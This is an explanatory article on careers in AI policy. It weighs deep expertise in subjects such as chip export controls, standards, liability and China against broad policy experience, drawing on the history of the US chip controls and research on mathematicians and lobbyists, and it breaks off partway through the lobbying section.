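# Specialist and generalist careers in AI governance and policy

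## What specialists and generalists do in AI policy

AI policy is the work of deciding what governments and companies should do about artificial intelligence, and carrying those decisions out. The people who do it include civil servants who write the rules for exporting AI chips, congressional staff who draft bills, researchers at think tanks, and policy teams inside AI companies. It was a niche field until late 2022 and 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot brought wide interest in regulating AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*.

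Employers value specialists mainly for their deep knowledge of one or two subjects. A subject can be a policy mechanism, such as export controls, or a field, such as China's AI industry. Generalists work across many policy subjects, and employers value them for their judgement, relationships and knowledge of how governments make policy. Newcomers tend to face the choice between depth and breadth when they pick a thesis topic or a fellowship, or when they decide whether to spend the next two years learning how the chip supply chain works or doing a junior job for a legislator, where the issues change from week to week.

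Specialist and generalist roles differ in emphasis. Most AI jobs in the US government call for some mix of subject expertise, institutional knowledge and skill at building relationships, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. Institutional knowledge means knowing which agency does what, who the key staff are, how a bill passes and what is politically possible at the moment. Specialists still need some of this knowledge, and generalists need to understand AI systems well enough to follow a conversation about how they work.

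People entering any kind of policy work face a choice between specialising and generalising. *Should You Be a Policy Generalist or Specialist?* (Taylor, 2013) suggests that most people who ask which to be have already answered the question through their classes and jobs, sometimes by accident. *Policy Generalists Make Better Leaders*, also by Taylor, calls a rigid line between the two somewhat misleading, since an analyst in a small organisation often has one area of their own and contributes to several others. Technology Liberation Front's *A Guide on Breaking Into Technology Policy* (2017) says that specialising matters but that choosing a subject is much less straightforward, because technology issues keep changing and overlapping. Someone who specialises therefore risks choosing a subject that no longer matters in a few years.

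### Who gives the advice

Most writing on the choice between specialist and generalist careers in AI policy is advice based on experience and conversations, and much of it comes from three organisations.

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit, started in 2011 and funded by donations, that offers free career guides, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice. In *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, it says it can most help people who want their careers to do as much good as possible and who take the prospect of rapid AI progress seriously.

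The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does research for decision-makers and trains people to enter the field. Its three-month fellowships in London and Washington take beginners and experienced professionals from neighbouring fields. In *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, GovAI asks applicants for relevant expertise and judgement about which research is worth doing.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-partisan American nonprofit, runs the free website Emerging Tech Policy Careers. Its fellowship trains experts on AI and biosecurity and places them in the federal government or think tanks, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Horizon also runs a part-time programme for people who are not ready for a full placement. It is aimed at mid-career professionals moving into AI policy, graduate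 students, professors, and experienced policy people newly interested in AI, according to the La Follette School's announcement, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

All three are trying to bring people into the field, and two of them run programmes that need applicants. Their advice also focuses more on the United States. 80,000 Hours in particular writes for readers who will put impact ahead of pay or security, and someone with other priorities could reasonably weigh the same facts differently.

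The word "generalist" has a second use in this field, which causes confusion. In 2026 posts about hiring at AI safety organisations, it usually means people who build and run organisations, such as programme managers, operations staff, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. These people seem to be scarce. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that fast-growing organisations often struggle to fill senior management and operations roles, and GovAI has an Applied Track, separate from its Research Track, for people who want to do this sort of work. But an operations director may never work on policy, and a good one is a specialist in operations. A shortage of operations directors is therefore no reason for someone choosing between export controls and broad policy experience to prefer either. The two meanings overlap in policy engagement staff, who are on GovAI's list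 of the roles most in demand and whose job is much closer to that of a policy generalist.

### The subjects a specialist might master

Compute governance means using control or knowledge of AI chips and data centres to govern AI. Training an advanced model takes a great many chips, which are physical things that someone makes, sells and installs. Specialists work on questions such as how much computing power should trigger a legal duty and how a regulator could check what a data centre is being used for.

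Export controls are rules on which goods and technologies may leave a country and who may receive them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the American controls on AI chips. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives the example of the first American restrictions, which set a limit on chip performance in October 2022. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the limit. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close a different gap, which had let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud. In both cases officials knew what they wanted. Specialists contribute by knowing which measure of performance a chip designer can work around and how the law has to define "access".

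Technical standards are agreed specifications for how to build, test or secure a system. The main American standards body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, which produces standards and benchmarks for judging the safety and performance of AI systems. Much of the work is defining phrases like "properly tested" precisely enough that two laboratories would check them in the same way.

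Liability law determines who pays when an AI system causes harm. This could be the developer, the business that deployed the system or the person using it, and a specialist needs to know what an injured person would have to prove against each. *The US AI policy landscape*, an overview from 80,000 Hours, groups liability rules with export controls, safety evaluations and research funding as policy tools that readers can choose between by starting with the risk that worries them most.

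China expertise covers the country's AI companies, its government's policies and its relations with the United States. Serious work usually requires reading Chinese. Unlike the other four, this expertise is knowledge of a place, so it applies to many policies rather than one.

Some AI policy specialties overlap more than others. Chip export controls are one way of governing compute and are also central to American policy towards China, so a person who masters them will learn a good part of both subjects. Liability has much less to do with chips, so a lawyer who moved to compute governance after five years on liability would have to learn most of the technical material from scratch.

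### Five ways to specialise

People can specialise in at least five ways: by institution, type of work, policy area, lever of government or type of workplace. One person might know Congress in depth, another might do research on any topic, and another might work only on health. A lever is a means by which government acts, such as regulation, legislation or spending. The type of workplace is the kind of organisation someone is used to, such as a think tank or an agency.

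A person might work on drug regulation at a think tank, then move to a congressional office, and then to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research.

In the first job, this person studies and writes about how government should approve and monitor medicines, working on regulation from outside. The move to Congress changes the workplace, the institution, the type of work and the policy lever, which is now legislation. Briefings, negotiations and draft bills replace long reports. Knowledge of drug regulation is still useful and may well be why the office made the offer. But drug regulation will probably take up less of the week than before, because each staff member in a member's personal office covers a set of issues, called a portfolio.

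The move to the NSF again changes most of what is useful to know. The NSF exerts influence mainly by funding research and doesn't approve drugs as the Food and Drug Administration does, so detailed knowledge of how a medicine reaches the market loses most of its use. The years in Congress become useful instead, because someone who has worked there knows how Congress sets an agency's budget and whom to call about it, and has some idea of what the House science committee, which oversees the NSF, is likely to ask.

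After two moves, the person who began as a specialist in drug regulation is closer to a generalist in science policy, though neither move looked like a decision to give up specialising. This single example shows how someone can gradually lose a specialism while their career is going well, but it cannot show how common such careers are.

People can specialize in one AI policy area while changing workplaces and types of work. For example, someone might study chip export controls at a think tank, join the staff of a congressional committee that handles them, and then help write the rules at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Their institution, workplace, policy lever and type of work all change, but they stay in the same policy area, and each employer hires them for their growing knowledge of it. Many people who are generalists by policy area are specialists in an institution. Someone might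 spend fifteen years in Congress working on health, then energy, then AI, and few people outside Congress would know as much about how it works.

### Research, implementation and engagement

The type of work affects how much depth a job requires. Miles Brundage (2024), who then managed a team at OpenAI and had earlier worked in universities and at the US Department of Energy, divides AI policy into research, implementation and engagement. Research includes policy development, which means working out concrete proposals for what a government or company should do and how to carry them out. Implementation means putting a decision into effect, and engagement means dealing with people who are affected by a policy or have a say in it.

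Some jobs involve only one of these kinds of work. Brundage's examples are an academic who studies the design of international institutions and a company employee who leads relations with particular outside groups. Other jobs combine them, such as those on an AI company's trust and safety team, which deals with misuse of the company's products. The team does a lot of implementation, with some research and engagement. GovAI researchers do their own policy engagement, so a job there would not suit someone who wants to write papers and leave engagement to colleagues.

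*Don't Say "I Want to Work In AI Policy"* (henryj, 2025), a short LessWrong essay, similarly divides policy work into a rough pipeline from ideas, through advocacy, to laws and their enforcement. According to the essay, research needs deep subject knowledge, advocacy needs political skill and relationships, and implementation needs relationships and an understanding of bureaucracy. Researchers would then be specialists, and nearly everyone else would be a generalist.

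The division between specialist and generalist work is less clear than the essay suggests, at least for implementation. Whoever enforces a chip rule has to understand chips, and 80,000 Hours counts building evaluations and audits as part of putting a policy into practice. Some research also depends more on political knowledge than technical depth, such as working out whether a proposal could pass and which coalition would support it. The essay's advice to spend an hour trying the actual work still holds, because people who say they want to work in AI policy are usually drawn to one or two parts of the process, and this is a quick way to find out which.

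Brundage advises people to explore widely but also have a niche, a topic or set of topics that they were the first or the best to tackle. He worries about dilettantes with no substance, but thinks many people explore too little, and that those who read only what everyone else reads end up saying the same things. He acknowledges that this is one practitioner's opinion, formed mostly around research jobs.

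### Career capital

Whether a move makes sense depends partly on the career capital it leaves a person with, meaning the knowledge, skills, contacts and credentials that make later jobs attainable. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* also includes character and "runway", the length of time someone could live comfortably without an income. Besides degrees, credentials in this sense include a reference, a reputation or a good blog, which can also convince an employer.

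Specialists and generalists build different kinds of career capital. A specialist in standards gains technical knowledge, publications and a reputation among the few hundred people who care about the subject. A generalist gains contacts across offices and a working sense of procedure and timing that is hard to put on a CV. The specialist's career capital is easier to show to a stranger, but some of it loses value if the subject fades or the next job is in another field, as happened to the drug regulation expert at the NSF. The generalist's holds its value better when the topic changes, but may hold it less well after a move to another capital city, where the contacts are of little use.

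Becoming a generalist doesn't have to delay a move into policy. 80,000 Hours warn against collecting prestigious but generic experience, such as consulting, when a more direct route exists. They also think that people with a graduate degree or long work experience often wrongly assume they need a policy degree too. They give the example of Rashida Polk, a nurse for eight years who wanted to work on preventing pandemics and joined the Horizon Fellowship. In under two years, Polk was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy*, a guide from the Horizon Institute, recommends that students do internships to test their fit and build career capital.

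Timing affects the value of this work because much policy change happens in policy windows, short periods when a previously stuck policy can pass. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* (2026) advises people to build both expertise and connections before a window opens.

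## How deep expertise in one subject leads to influence

Specialists usually gain influence by learning a subject that few others are studying and becoming known for it before a policy window opens. When it opens, officials who have no time to learn the subject turn to whoever already knows it.

Deep expertise is more likely to lead to influence in a neglected subject, because officials already have experts to call in a crowded one. 80,000 Hours think that one substantial, widely read analysis of a technical policy issue can make someone a credible voice, even without a long CV. They also think most decision-makers are intelligent generalists who want someone to explain, for instance, what a limit on computing power would mean in practice. Experts often explain such things badly. Dewey Murdick, director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown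 University, wrote in *Nature* that experts who get a hearing are tempted to begin with their latest results. According to CSET, Murdick advised them to explain first why the issue matters more than a policymaker's other priorities.

Specialists have little control over when an opportunity to change policy arises. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, a month and a half after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Restrictions on cigarette advertising came years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. *The US AI policy landscape* gives the example of COVID-19, when people who had worked on biosecurity for years became trusted advisers on major decisions. Someone who took up the subject in March 2020 would have been competing with them. The example leaves out the biosecurity specialists whom nobody consulted and those who had left the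 field by 2019.

### How chip export controls became policy

The best-known case in AI policy began at CSET. Most policymakers weren't thinking about AI in 2019, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*. But CSET, under its founding director Jason Matheny, started studying export controls, along with data protection and cybersecurity.

Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, as the stage of chip production at which a few countries could cut China off. The Dutch company ASML made all of the most advanced machines, which cost more than $100 million each, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next most advanced kind. Khan reasoned that without this equipment, and other advanced tools from the United States and Japan, Chinese factories would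 eventually manage 90-nanometre chips at best. Leading AI chips needed 16 nanometres or less. Khan also listed the risks, including lost sales for the equipment makers and retaliation by China.

Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, advised the government to control chipmaking equipment first, leave general-purpose AI software alone, and wait before widening controls on the chips themselves. Flynn argued that if China lost access to foreign chips but could still buy chipmaking equipment, it would build up its own chip industry. Flynn's example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used a domestic design, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years.

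CSET kept working on the subject. Its *AI Chips* announced further reports on the supply chain, and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) discussed the security benefits of China's dependence on imported chips. According to CSET, Ben Buchanan, another of its researchers, testified to the Senate banking committee on export control reform.

Several of these people then went into government. Matheny held three White House posts at once under President Biden, as The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024) describes. Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security, according to CSET. Khan joined the National Security Council in April 2021. Buchanan also worked there and later became the White House special adviser on AI, according to a Cipher Brief transcript (2024).

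On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the means of making them. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most expansive export control action in decades. Officials went further than Flynn had advised in 2020, because they controlled both chips and equipment.

### Expertise, contacts and timing

Contacts clearly affected who got the jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on government records showing that Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow people with specialised skills from universities and think tanks. At the time, almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.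 Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, an AI company that later urged the government to keep the chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that people who entered government this way might be serving their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that they had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The records show how Buchanan was able to join the government, but not that donors directed policy.

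Buchanan's expertise is hard to separate from his contacts because he gained both at CSET. He worked there for Matheny on a neglected subject, and Matheny later needed people who knew about it.

Timing also helped. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security under Biden, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that the first Trump administration was already on the same path. Its officials had worked to stop sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China. Policy's general direction was therefore set before Matheny and colleagues took office, and Matheny left the White House four months before the October 2022 rules came out.

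The work also needed people with other skills. Estevez came from a long career in defence. His checklist for major controls covered what officials wanted to achieve, whether the control would achieve it, whether they could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether they needed allies and how the other side might retaliate. A chip specialist is most useful on whether a control would work and how to enforce it. Persuading Japan and the Netherlands to join in was a job for negotiators. Slesinger, who had worked in government but had no inside knowledge of the team behind the rules, guessed in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine* that it had strong backing from above, moved fast, knew how to get agencies to agree and brought in outside experts.

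80,000 Hours warns that even after a policy passes, it is usually hard to know whether a particular piece of research made a difference. CSET's expertise probably affected which parts of the chip supply chain officials targeted, and it made CSET's researchers credible candidates for government jobs. There is much less reason to credit that expertise with the original decision to hold back China's chip industry.

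### The controls since 2022

Officials soon needed technical help again. Nvidia got its chips under the American limit by reducing the speed at which they exchange data with each other. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia sold China one chip that ran at 400 and another at 300, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The government added both to the controlled list in 2023.

In 2025 the second Trump administration rolled back the broad controls. The Washington Examiner reported that the administration rescinded the Biden rule on chip exports, but Estevez told The Wire China in 2026 that officials had only announced they would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, which covered exports to many countries besides China, and that it was still on the books. The administration also let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip far above the limit Estevez's team had set.

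Specialists had less say during this period. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) described Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, making deals directly with the president, and quoted a former official from the first Trump and Biden administrations as saying, "Export controls aren't in vogue." The bureau also lost many experienced staff. Estevez blamed this partly on the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project, which forced some people out.

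Interest in controls then revived over a narrower question, Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in rented data centres abroad. The House voted to close this gap in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule on such remote access on November 16, 2026, according to *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*, from the Center for a New American Security.

Knowing only the diffusion rule became much less useful in 2025, and a year later it was more useful to understand how companies rent computing power. CSET's researchers have changed topics as the policy questions changed. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen studied how to check where a chip is, which would help to catch smugglers. They recommend estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to signals, plus a few physical inspections, according to CSET. Chhabra now works for Anthropic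 and still argues for export controls, as in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

### The case for something "specific and boring"

Some people who work in biosecurity and AI policy think newcomers should become experts on even narrower subjects, or "very specific and boring topics". They think too many people spend months on grand strategy, such as designing new UN bodies, and never find out whether a decision-maker could use the result. They cite someone who started out as an analyst of obscure government budgets and became very successful in biosecurity.

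Their suggested topics include:

- how liability law would treat a laboratory that publishes a dangerous virus sequence
- what a president can make AI companies do without a new law
- how companies check who their customers are
- how the rules on 3D-printed guns work
- what software the government buys, and how

The argument for deep expertise is that officials can act only on specific proposals. Telling an agency to monitor disease better doesn't tell it what to change. A useful proposal names the agency, the office within it and the requirement that office should change.

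Some people who believe deep expertise leads to influence suggest that a newcomer start by talking to five or ten people who know the subject, leaving the busiest and most intimidating until last. The newcomer could then write down exactly what one agency or funder should do, ask experts what is wrong with the proposal, and publish the parts that hold up, even if the conclusion is that the topic is not worth pursuing.

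Some topics will be dead ends. One suggested topic was whether companies could patent a dangerous technology to stop others from using it. This would spread the technology, because an American patent requires the inventor to publish how the invention works and expires after about twenty years. Supporters of narrow topics accept such failures because the researcher gets a clear answer and can move on.

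Critics reply that the problem is bad strategy research, and that junior people can do good strategy research. Tamay Besiroglu wrote a master's thesis on whether new ideas in machine learning are getting harder to find. The thesis contributed to later work at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and Besiroglu became its deputy director. Michael Webb did similarly abstract work on the whole economy as a PhD student, then held senior positions in the British government and at DeepMind. Abstract research can also change policy over decades, as economic theory did for the European Union's carbon trading system.

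These critics agree that beginners need feedback, but think they can get it on big questions too. A forecast of AI progress concerns strategy, for example, but the forecaster can check it against data. Universities and established research groups also provide supervision that someone working alone doesn't have. The examples of two successful careers and one budget analyst are weak evidence, though. Neither side has counted the people who tried each approach and failed.

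Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two meanings of the advice to "pick something boring." It can mean that junior people generally do more good with a narrow topic than with strategy, or only that the field currently has too few narrow experts, so the next person to enter should lean that way. Someone could accept the second claim and still tell a gifted economist to study strategy. One economist who defended strategy research was unsure whether the field needed strategy or narrow expertise more, but thought an open policy window had made ready-to-use proposals more valuable.

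Another objection is that a lawyer could answer most of the suggested questions in between a week and six months. This may well be true of individual questions, which is a reason to build a career around a subject that keeps raising new questions, as chip controls have.

### How the five subjects compare

Learning times depend heavily on what a person already knows, so the estimates here are rough. They assume full-time work on the subject.

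| Subject | Time to learn | Where else the knowledge is useful | Dependence on one government's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | About a year with a technical background | Export controls, data-centre security, checking compliance with international agreements | Medium |
| Export controls | One to two years for the rules and the supply chain | Sanctions, customer checks, controls on other technologies | High |
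| Technical standards | One to two years, some of it on committees | Auditing, testing inside companies, work in other countries | Low to medium |
| Liability law | About three years for an American law degree | Consumer protection, insurance, other American lawsuits | Low |
| China | Several years without prior Chinese | Trade, security, diplomacy, business | Medium |

A law degree or fluency in Chinese takes more than a year to acquire, although some people think anyone can master a niche in that time. People who already have such expertise have an advantage when an opportunity to influence policy arises, because few others can catch up by then.

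Export controls are the most exposed to politics. A president can loosen them without Congress, and did so with the H200 chip. Liability is much less exposed because American state courts and legislatures keep deciding cases and passing laws whatever Washington does. But a liability expert who moves to another country has to learn a different legal system. Expertise in standards transfers more easily, because an AI company and a foreign regulator may both want the same test.

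China specialists can stay useful when policy changes direction, because a government that wants a deal with Beijing needs them as much as one that wants to restrict China. However, most White House jobs require a security clearance, and *The US AI policy landscape* warns that worrying foreign ties can make one harder to get. Long stays and close contacts in China could therefore count against these specialists.

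Someone drawn to export controls can learn the rest of compute governance with fairly little extra work. Companies and other governments also want that knowledge, so it gives the specialist other options if demand for export control expertise falls.

### Where the path fails

A specialist can lose influence even when their subject is still important. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of AI policymaking below the federal level in the United States, found that lawmakers at first deferred to nonpartisan experts and often compromised. Agreement became harder as AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over and as lobbyists became better organised. Nonpartisan experts may therefore have the most influence early, before many people are paying attention.

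A specialist's subject may also never come up. People tell the CSET story because it worked, and nobody keeps a list of specialists who spent ten years on a topic that never did. One way to lower the risk is to choose a subject that comes up on a schedule. Bills in Congress rarely pass on their own, and most policy changes are made through bills that have to pass, such as the annual defence bill. An expert on that bill gets a chance to influence policy every year, although it may be a small one.

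Specialists may also favour the solutions they know best. *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors* (Trein, Lemke and Varone, 2026) surveyed more than 190 organisations and individuals involved in AI governance in France, Germany and Switzerland. The generalists, such as trade unions and public interest groups, were active in several policy sectors, while the specialists, such as professional associations and public administrations, worked mostly in one. Generalists were more likely to support a single set of AI rules for all sectors, and specialists leaned towards separate rules for each. Respondents from fields with many specialists, such as health, were markedly less supportive of bringing their own field under a general AI framework.

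The researchers call this evidence "indicative". It is also about organisations' roles in policymaking, so it can't show that specialising changes individuals' views. Health bodies might be protecting their remit, or they might know of good reasons why medical AI needs its own rules.

Older evidence suggests that practice with one method can make people miss a better one. In a 1942 experiment, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles with the same type of solution, then others with a much simpler one. Nobody in the main group found the simpler solution, compared with over 60% of a group he had warned to be careful.

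An export control specialist could make a similar mistake by treating every problem with China as a reason for more controls. *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the controls cost American firms sales and sped up China's own chip industry. Estevez counters that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the Western system of technology controls during the Cold War. CoCom's control list kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. A specialist who reads only supporters of controls could easily miss this history.

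### Specialists in fast-moving fields

Specialists may have an advantage in a field changing as fast as AI. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) found that fast-changing subfields of mathematics favoured specialists over people who worked across several subjects. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely cut off from the West, and were further ahead in some subfields than in others. When the Soviet system collapsed, their results became available in the West, and those subfields sped up far more than the rest.

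The researchers followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. They measured how widely each had published before the collapse with this index:

D = 1 − √(Σ sᵢ²)

Here sᵢ is the share of a person's papers in subfield i, out of 33 subfields. Specialists had published in only one subfield, so they scored 0. Generalists were the top tenth, with scores above 0.290, roughly the score of someone who divides their papers equally between two subfields. The researchers then compared how each group's output changed after the collapse, counting each paper as one plus the number of later papers that cited it.

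In the slower subfields, specialists' output fell by about 22% relative to generalists'. In the faster subfields, specialists' output relative to generalists' was about 83% higher than that baseline. Together, these figures mean that specialists gained roughly 43% over generalists in the faster subfields. INSEAD Knowledge's *Creating, Fast and Slow*, a popular summary by one of the researchers, overstates the result by presenting it as specialists publishing 83% more papers.

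Generalists in fast subfields also did about 37% worse than generalists in slow ones. The pattern held in a comparison of 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar publication records. It also held among mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians who would compete for jobs.

Citations in mathematics are very different from influence in government, but part of the comparison is useful. These specialists already had deep expertise when the new knowledge arrived, much as Khan had studied chipmaking equipment before the 2022 controls. The study is therefore most encouraging for specialists whose subject is producing new technical questions. It is much less encouraging for specialists whose subject changes because a president stops enforcing a rule, since that gives them no new knowledge to build on.

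## How broad policy experience leads to influence

Generalists depend less than specialists on any one policy surviving. They usually start in jobs that cover many issues, where they learn how governments make decisions and build trust with the people they meet. They can then move to whichever office is deciding something important about AI.

In February 2026, 80,000 Hours advised people entering American AI policy to "focus on career capital rather than specialisation". Most entry-level policy jobs don't focus on AI, so anyone who considers only those that do will rule out most of the jobs that could teach them how policy works.

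### What early jobs teach

*The US AI policy landscape* argues that an internship in Congress may help a career more than an AI job that offers fewer contacts, less practical knowledge and a weaker credential. Interns don't get to specialise in the risks of AI and probably spend much of their time answering phones, but they can see which staff the legislator listens to and how the office decides whether to support a bill.

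The guide suggests judging a job by whom the person will meet, what they will learn, which skills they will practise and how impressive it will look to later employers. It emphasises meeting people and recommends building a wide network, because it is rarely clear early on which contacts will matter. These benefits can conflict. For example, a job at a famous organisation may offer better contacts but almost no feedback, while a manager at a little-known one may carefully correct every memo.

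80,000 Hours also recommends work that produces something to show, such as a policy memo, and experience with policy tools that governments use on AI. For example, someone who spends two years on energy research budgets learns a good deal about how the government could fund AI safety research. A general policy job can therefore teach some of what an AI policy specialist needs to know, even if the job doesn't involve AI.

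The plan is to build career capital first and later move into jobs with more direct influence on AI. But the advice doesn't make clear when to stop building, so someone could spend ten years preparing for a job they were ready for after four. *The US AI policy landscape* acknowledges that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. It also makes an exception for people who expect the most important decisions within a few years.

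### Trust and implementation

Relationships matter as much as subject expertise in US government work, according to 80,000 Hours. Politicians rely on advice from people they trust, and officials often settle matters in informal conversations. Building these relationships takes a lot of time. Someone moving into a new area of Washington policy might have 20 or 30 introductory coffees before finding a suitable job.

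80,000 Hours also thinks that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas. If a researcher designs an excellent safety test for AI models, somebody in government still has to find an agency with the legal power to require it, persuade other agencies not to block it, and draft wording that will survive a challenge in court. People learn much of this by watching other policies succeed or fail, including policies that have nothing to do with AI.

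The same review describes a case in which political skill was not enough. Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws mainly dealt with prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl drove the increase. Congress had the political skill to pass both laws, but probably needed a better understanding of how the drug supply was changing.

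### Moving to where the decisions are

The places that matter most for AI policy keep changing. Federal officials led on chip controls in 2022, but in September 2025 California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks. New York enacted rules for leading developers in January 2026. By then the president had signed an executive order meant to weaken state AI laws, which made federal decisions more important again. *The US AI policy landscape* therefore recommends building career capital that is useful in many places rather than working towards one narrow goal.

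Generalists can follow these changes because people in American policy often move between institutions. Staff go from Congress to federal agencies and sometimes back. The White House often recruits political appointees from its own party's congressional staff, and junior think tank researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into a new administration. Working in state government is also good preparation for federal work.

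Party politics limits this freedom. People who work in Congress almost always choose a party and stay with it, and 80,000 Hours warns that even a past donation can rule someone out of jobs with the other side. A Democratic staff member with excellent contacts has fewer chances to use them under a Republican president. Elections therefore affect generalists as well as specialists, but generalists lose access to jobs, while an export control specialist may find that officials have lost interest in the subject.

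### Strategic judgement

Experienced generalists offer strategic judgement about which policy to pursue and when. This involves comparing policies that might solve the same problem, seeing how they would affect each other, and knowing what is politically possible.

*The US AI policy landscape* lists inputs to AI, such as data, chips and talent; uses of AI, such as military operations and biology; and policy levers, such as testing, research funding and export controls. A policy can combine items from each list, so there are many combinations to compare, and one lever may reduce several risks.

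Suppose a senator wants to make it harder to build a biological weapon with help from an AI model. A liability expert suggests making developers pay for harm their models cause. A standards expert wants every developer to run the same test for dangerous biological knowledge. An export control expert recommends tighter limits on chips, so that fewer foreign companies can train such a model.

Each proposal changes what the others would achieve. A court deciding whether a developer was careless might ask whether its model had passed the standard test, so a weak test could protect careless companies from liability. Neither the test nor the liability rule would have much effect on a developer in China, which American courts would struggle to reach. Export controls might slow that developer, but they wouldn't help if an American company had already released a dangerous model for anyone to download.

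The senator's adviser also has to consider which committees would handle a bill. In the Senate, the Judiciary Committee deals with harms from AI and the Commerce Committee with industry standards, while export control reform has come before the Banking Committee. One bill covering all three subjects could easily get stuck. The adviser might suggest putting the test in the annual defence bill and leaving liability until courts can refer to the test. This could be good advice, but only if the test works, which the adviser would need a specialist to judge.

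Much of this judgement comes from experience. Anyone can look up an office's legal powers, but its informal influence is harder to see from outside. For example, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy brought agencies together to work on methods for evaluating AI, and affected how they used funding it didn't control. Brundage similarly thinks career advice is no substitute for practice, because people also have to learn when to ignore it.

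### How much subject knowledge a generalist needs

Emerging Tech Policy Careers says that many policy roles don't require deep subject expertise. Some people who have worked in US technology policy agree, and mention someone who had only minored in science but held a very technology-focused policy job. They also think that even a world expert is unlikely to use their exact specialty in government, unless they work in a laboratory or their field often comes up in policy, as cryptography does.

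80,000 Hours, however, says that jobs that demonstrate subject knowledge, such as work in industry or technical research, are often more valuable than a generic policy background. This partly conflicts with its advice to put career capital before specialisation, though that advice is about choosing a first policy job, while the remark about subject knowledge is about getting into government AI work. But someone who followed the advice for six or seven years without learning any subject well could end up with the generic background that 80,000 Hours considers often less valuable.

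A generalist's best work may also be invisible to employers. A congressional staff member may have rewritten the most important paragraph of a bill, but the bill carries a politician's name. Brundage says employers understand this and look beyond public profiles. He advises people to keep track of documents they helped shape, and perhaps to build a reputation outside their official work.

Competition makes this harder for beginners. In 2024 Brundage had the impression, without data, that there were too many junior AI policy researchers for the available jobs, and too few senior ones who could work independently and mentor others. He was writing about researchers. Still, a 24-year-old who offers an employer broad interests and good judgement will probably look much like the other applicants, since few people that age have had the chance to show good judgement on anything important.

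Broad experience can also stay shallow, leaving someone able to talk fluently about liability, standards and chips but unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one. Brundage advises having a niche as well, which guards against this, and he expects the niche to grow or change over the years. TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025) likewise argues that focusing on one policy area early won't limit someone, because they can add others later. That article is for engineers, who already have technical knowledge to build on.

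Having a niche is different from planning for one particular job. Brundage calls it impractical to plan for a "dream job", because the exact role is unlikely to be open at the right time, and even if it is, someone else may well get it. He also thinks it unwise, because people who fix on one role may miss better ones. For example, OpenAI didn't exist when he started out.

### Contacts and expertise in lobbying

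Lobbying provides some of the best data on whether contacts or expertise are worth more. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) studied about 37,000 people who lobbied the US federal government between 1999 and 2008. Lobbyists have to file reports that name their clients, the issues they worked on and the amount paid.

The researchers counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. They measured how narrowly each lobbyist worked with this index:

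H = Σ (Vᵢ / V)²

Here Vᵢ is the dollar value of a lobbyist's work on issue i, out of 76 possible issues, and V is the value of all their work. A lobbyist who works on a single issue scores 1. The average was 0.34, about the score of a lobbyist who divides their work equally between three issues.

They also used a simpler definition. Specialists did at least a quarter of their work, by value, on the same issue in every year they were active, and generalists never did more than a quarter on any issue. About a quarter of lobbyists fell into each group.

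Clients paid more for both contacts and expertise, but contacts were worth about twice as much:

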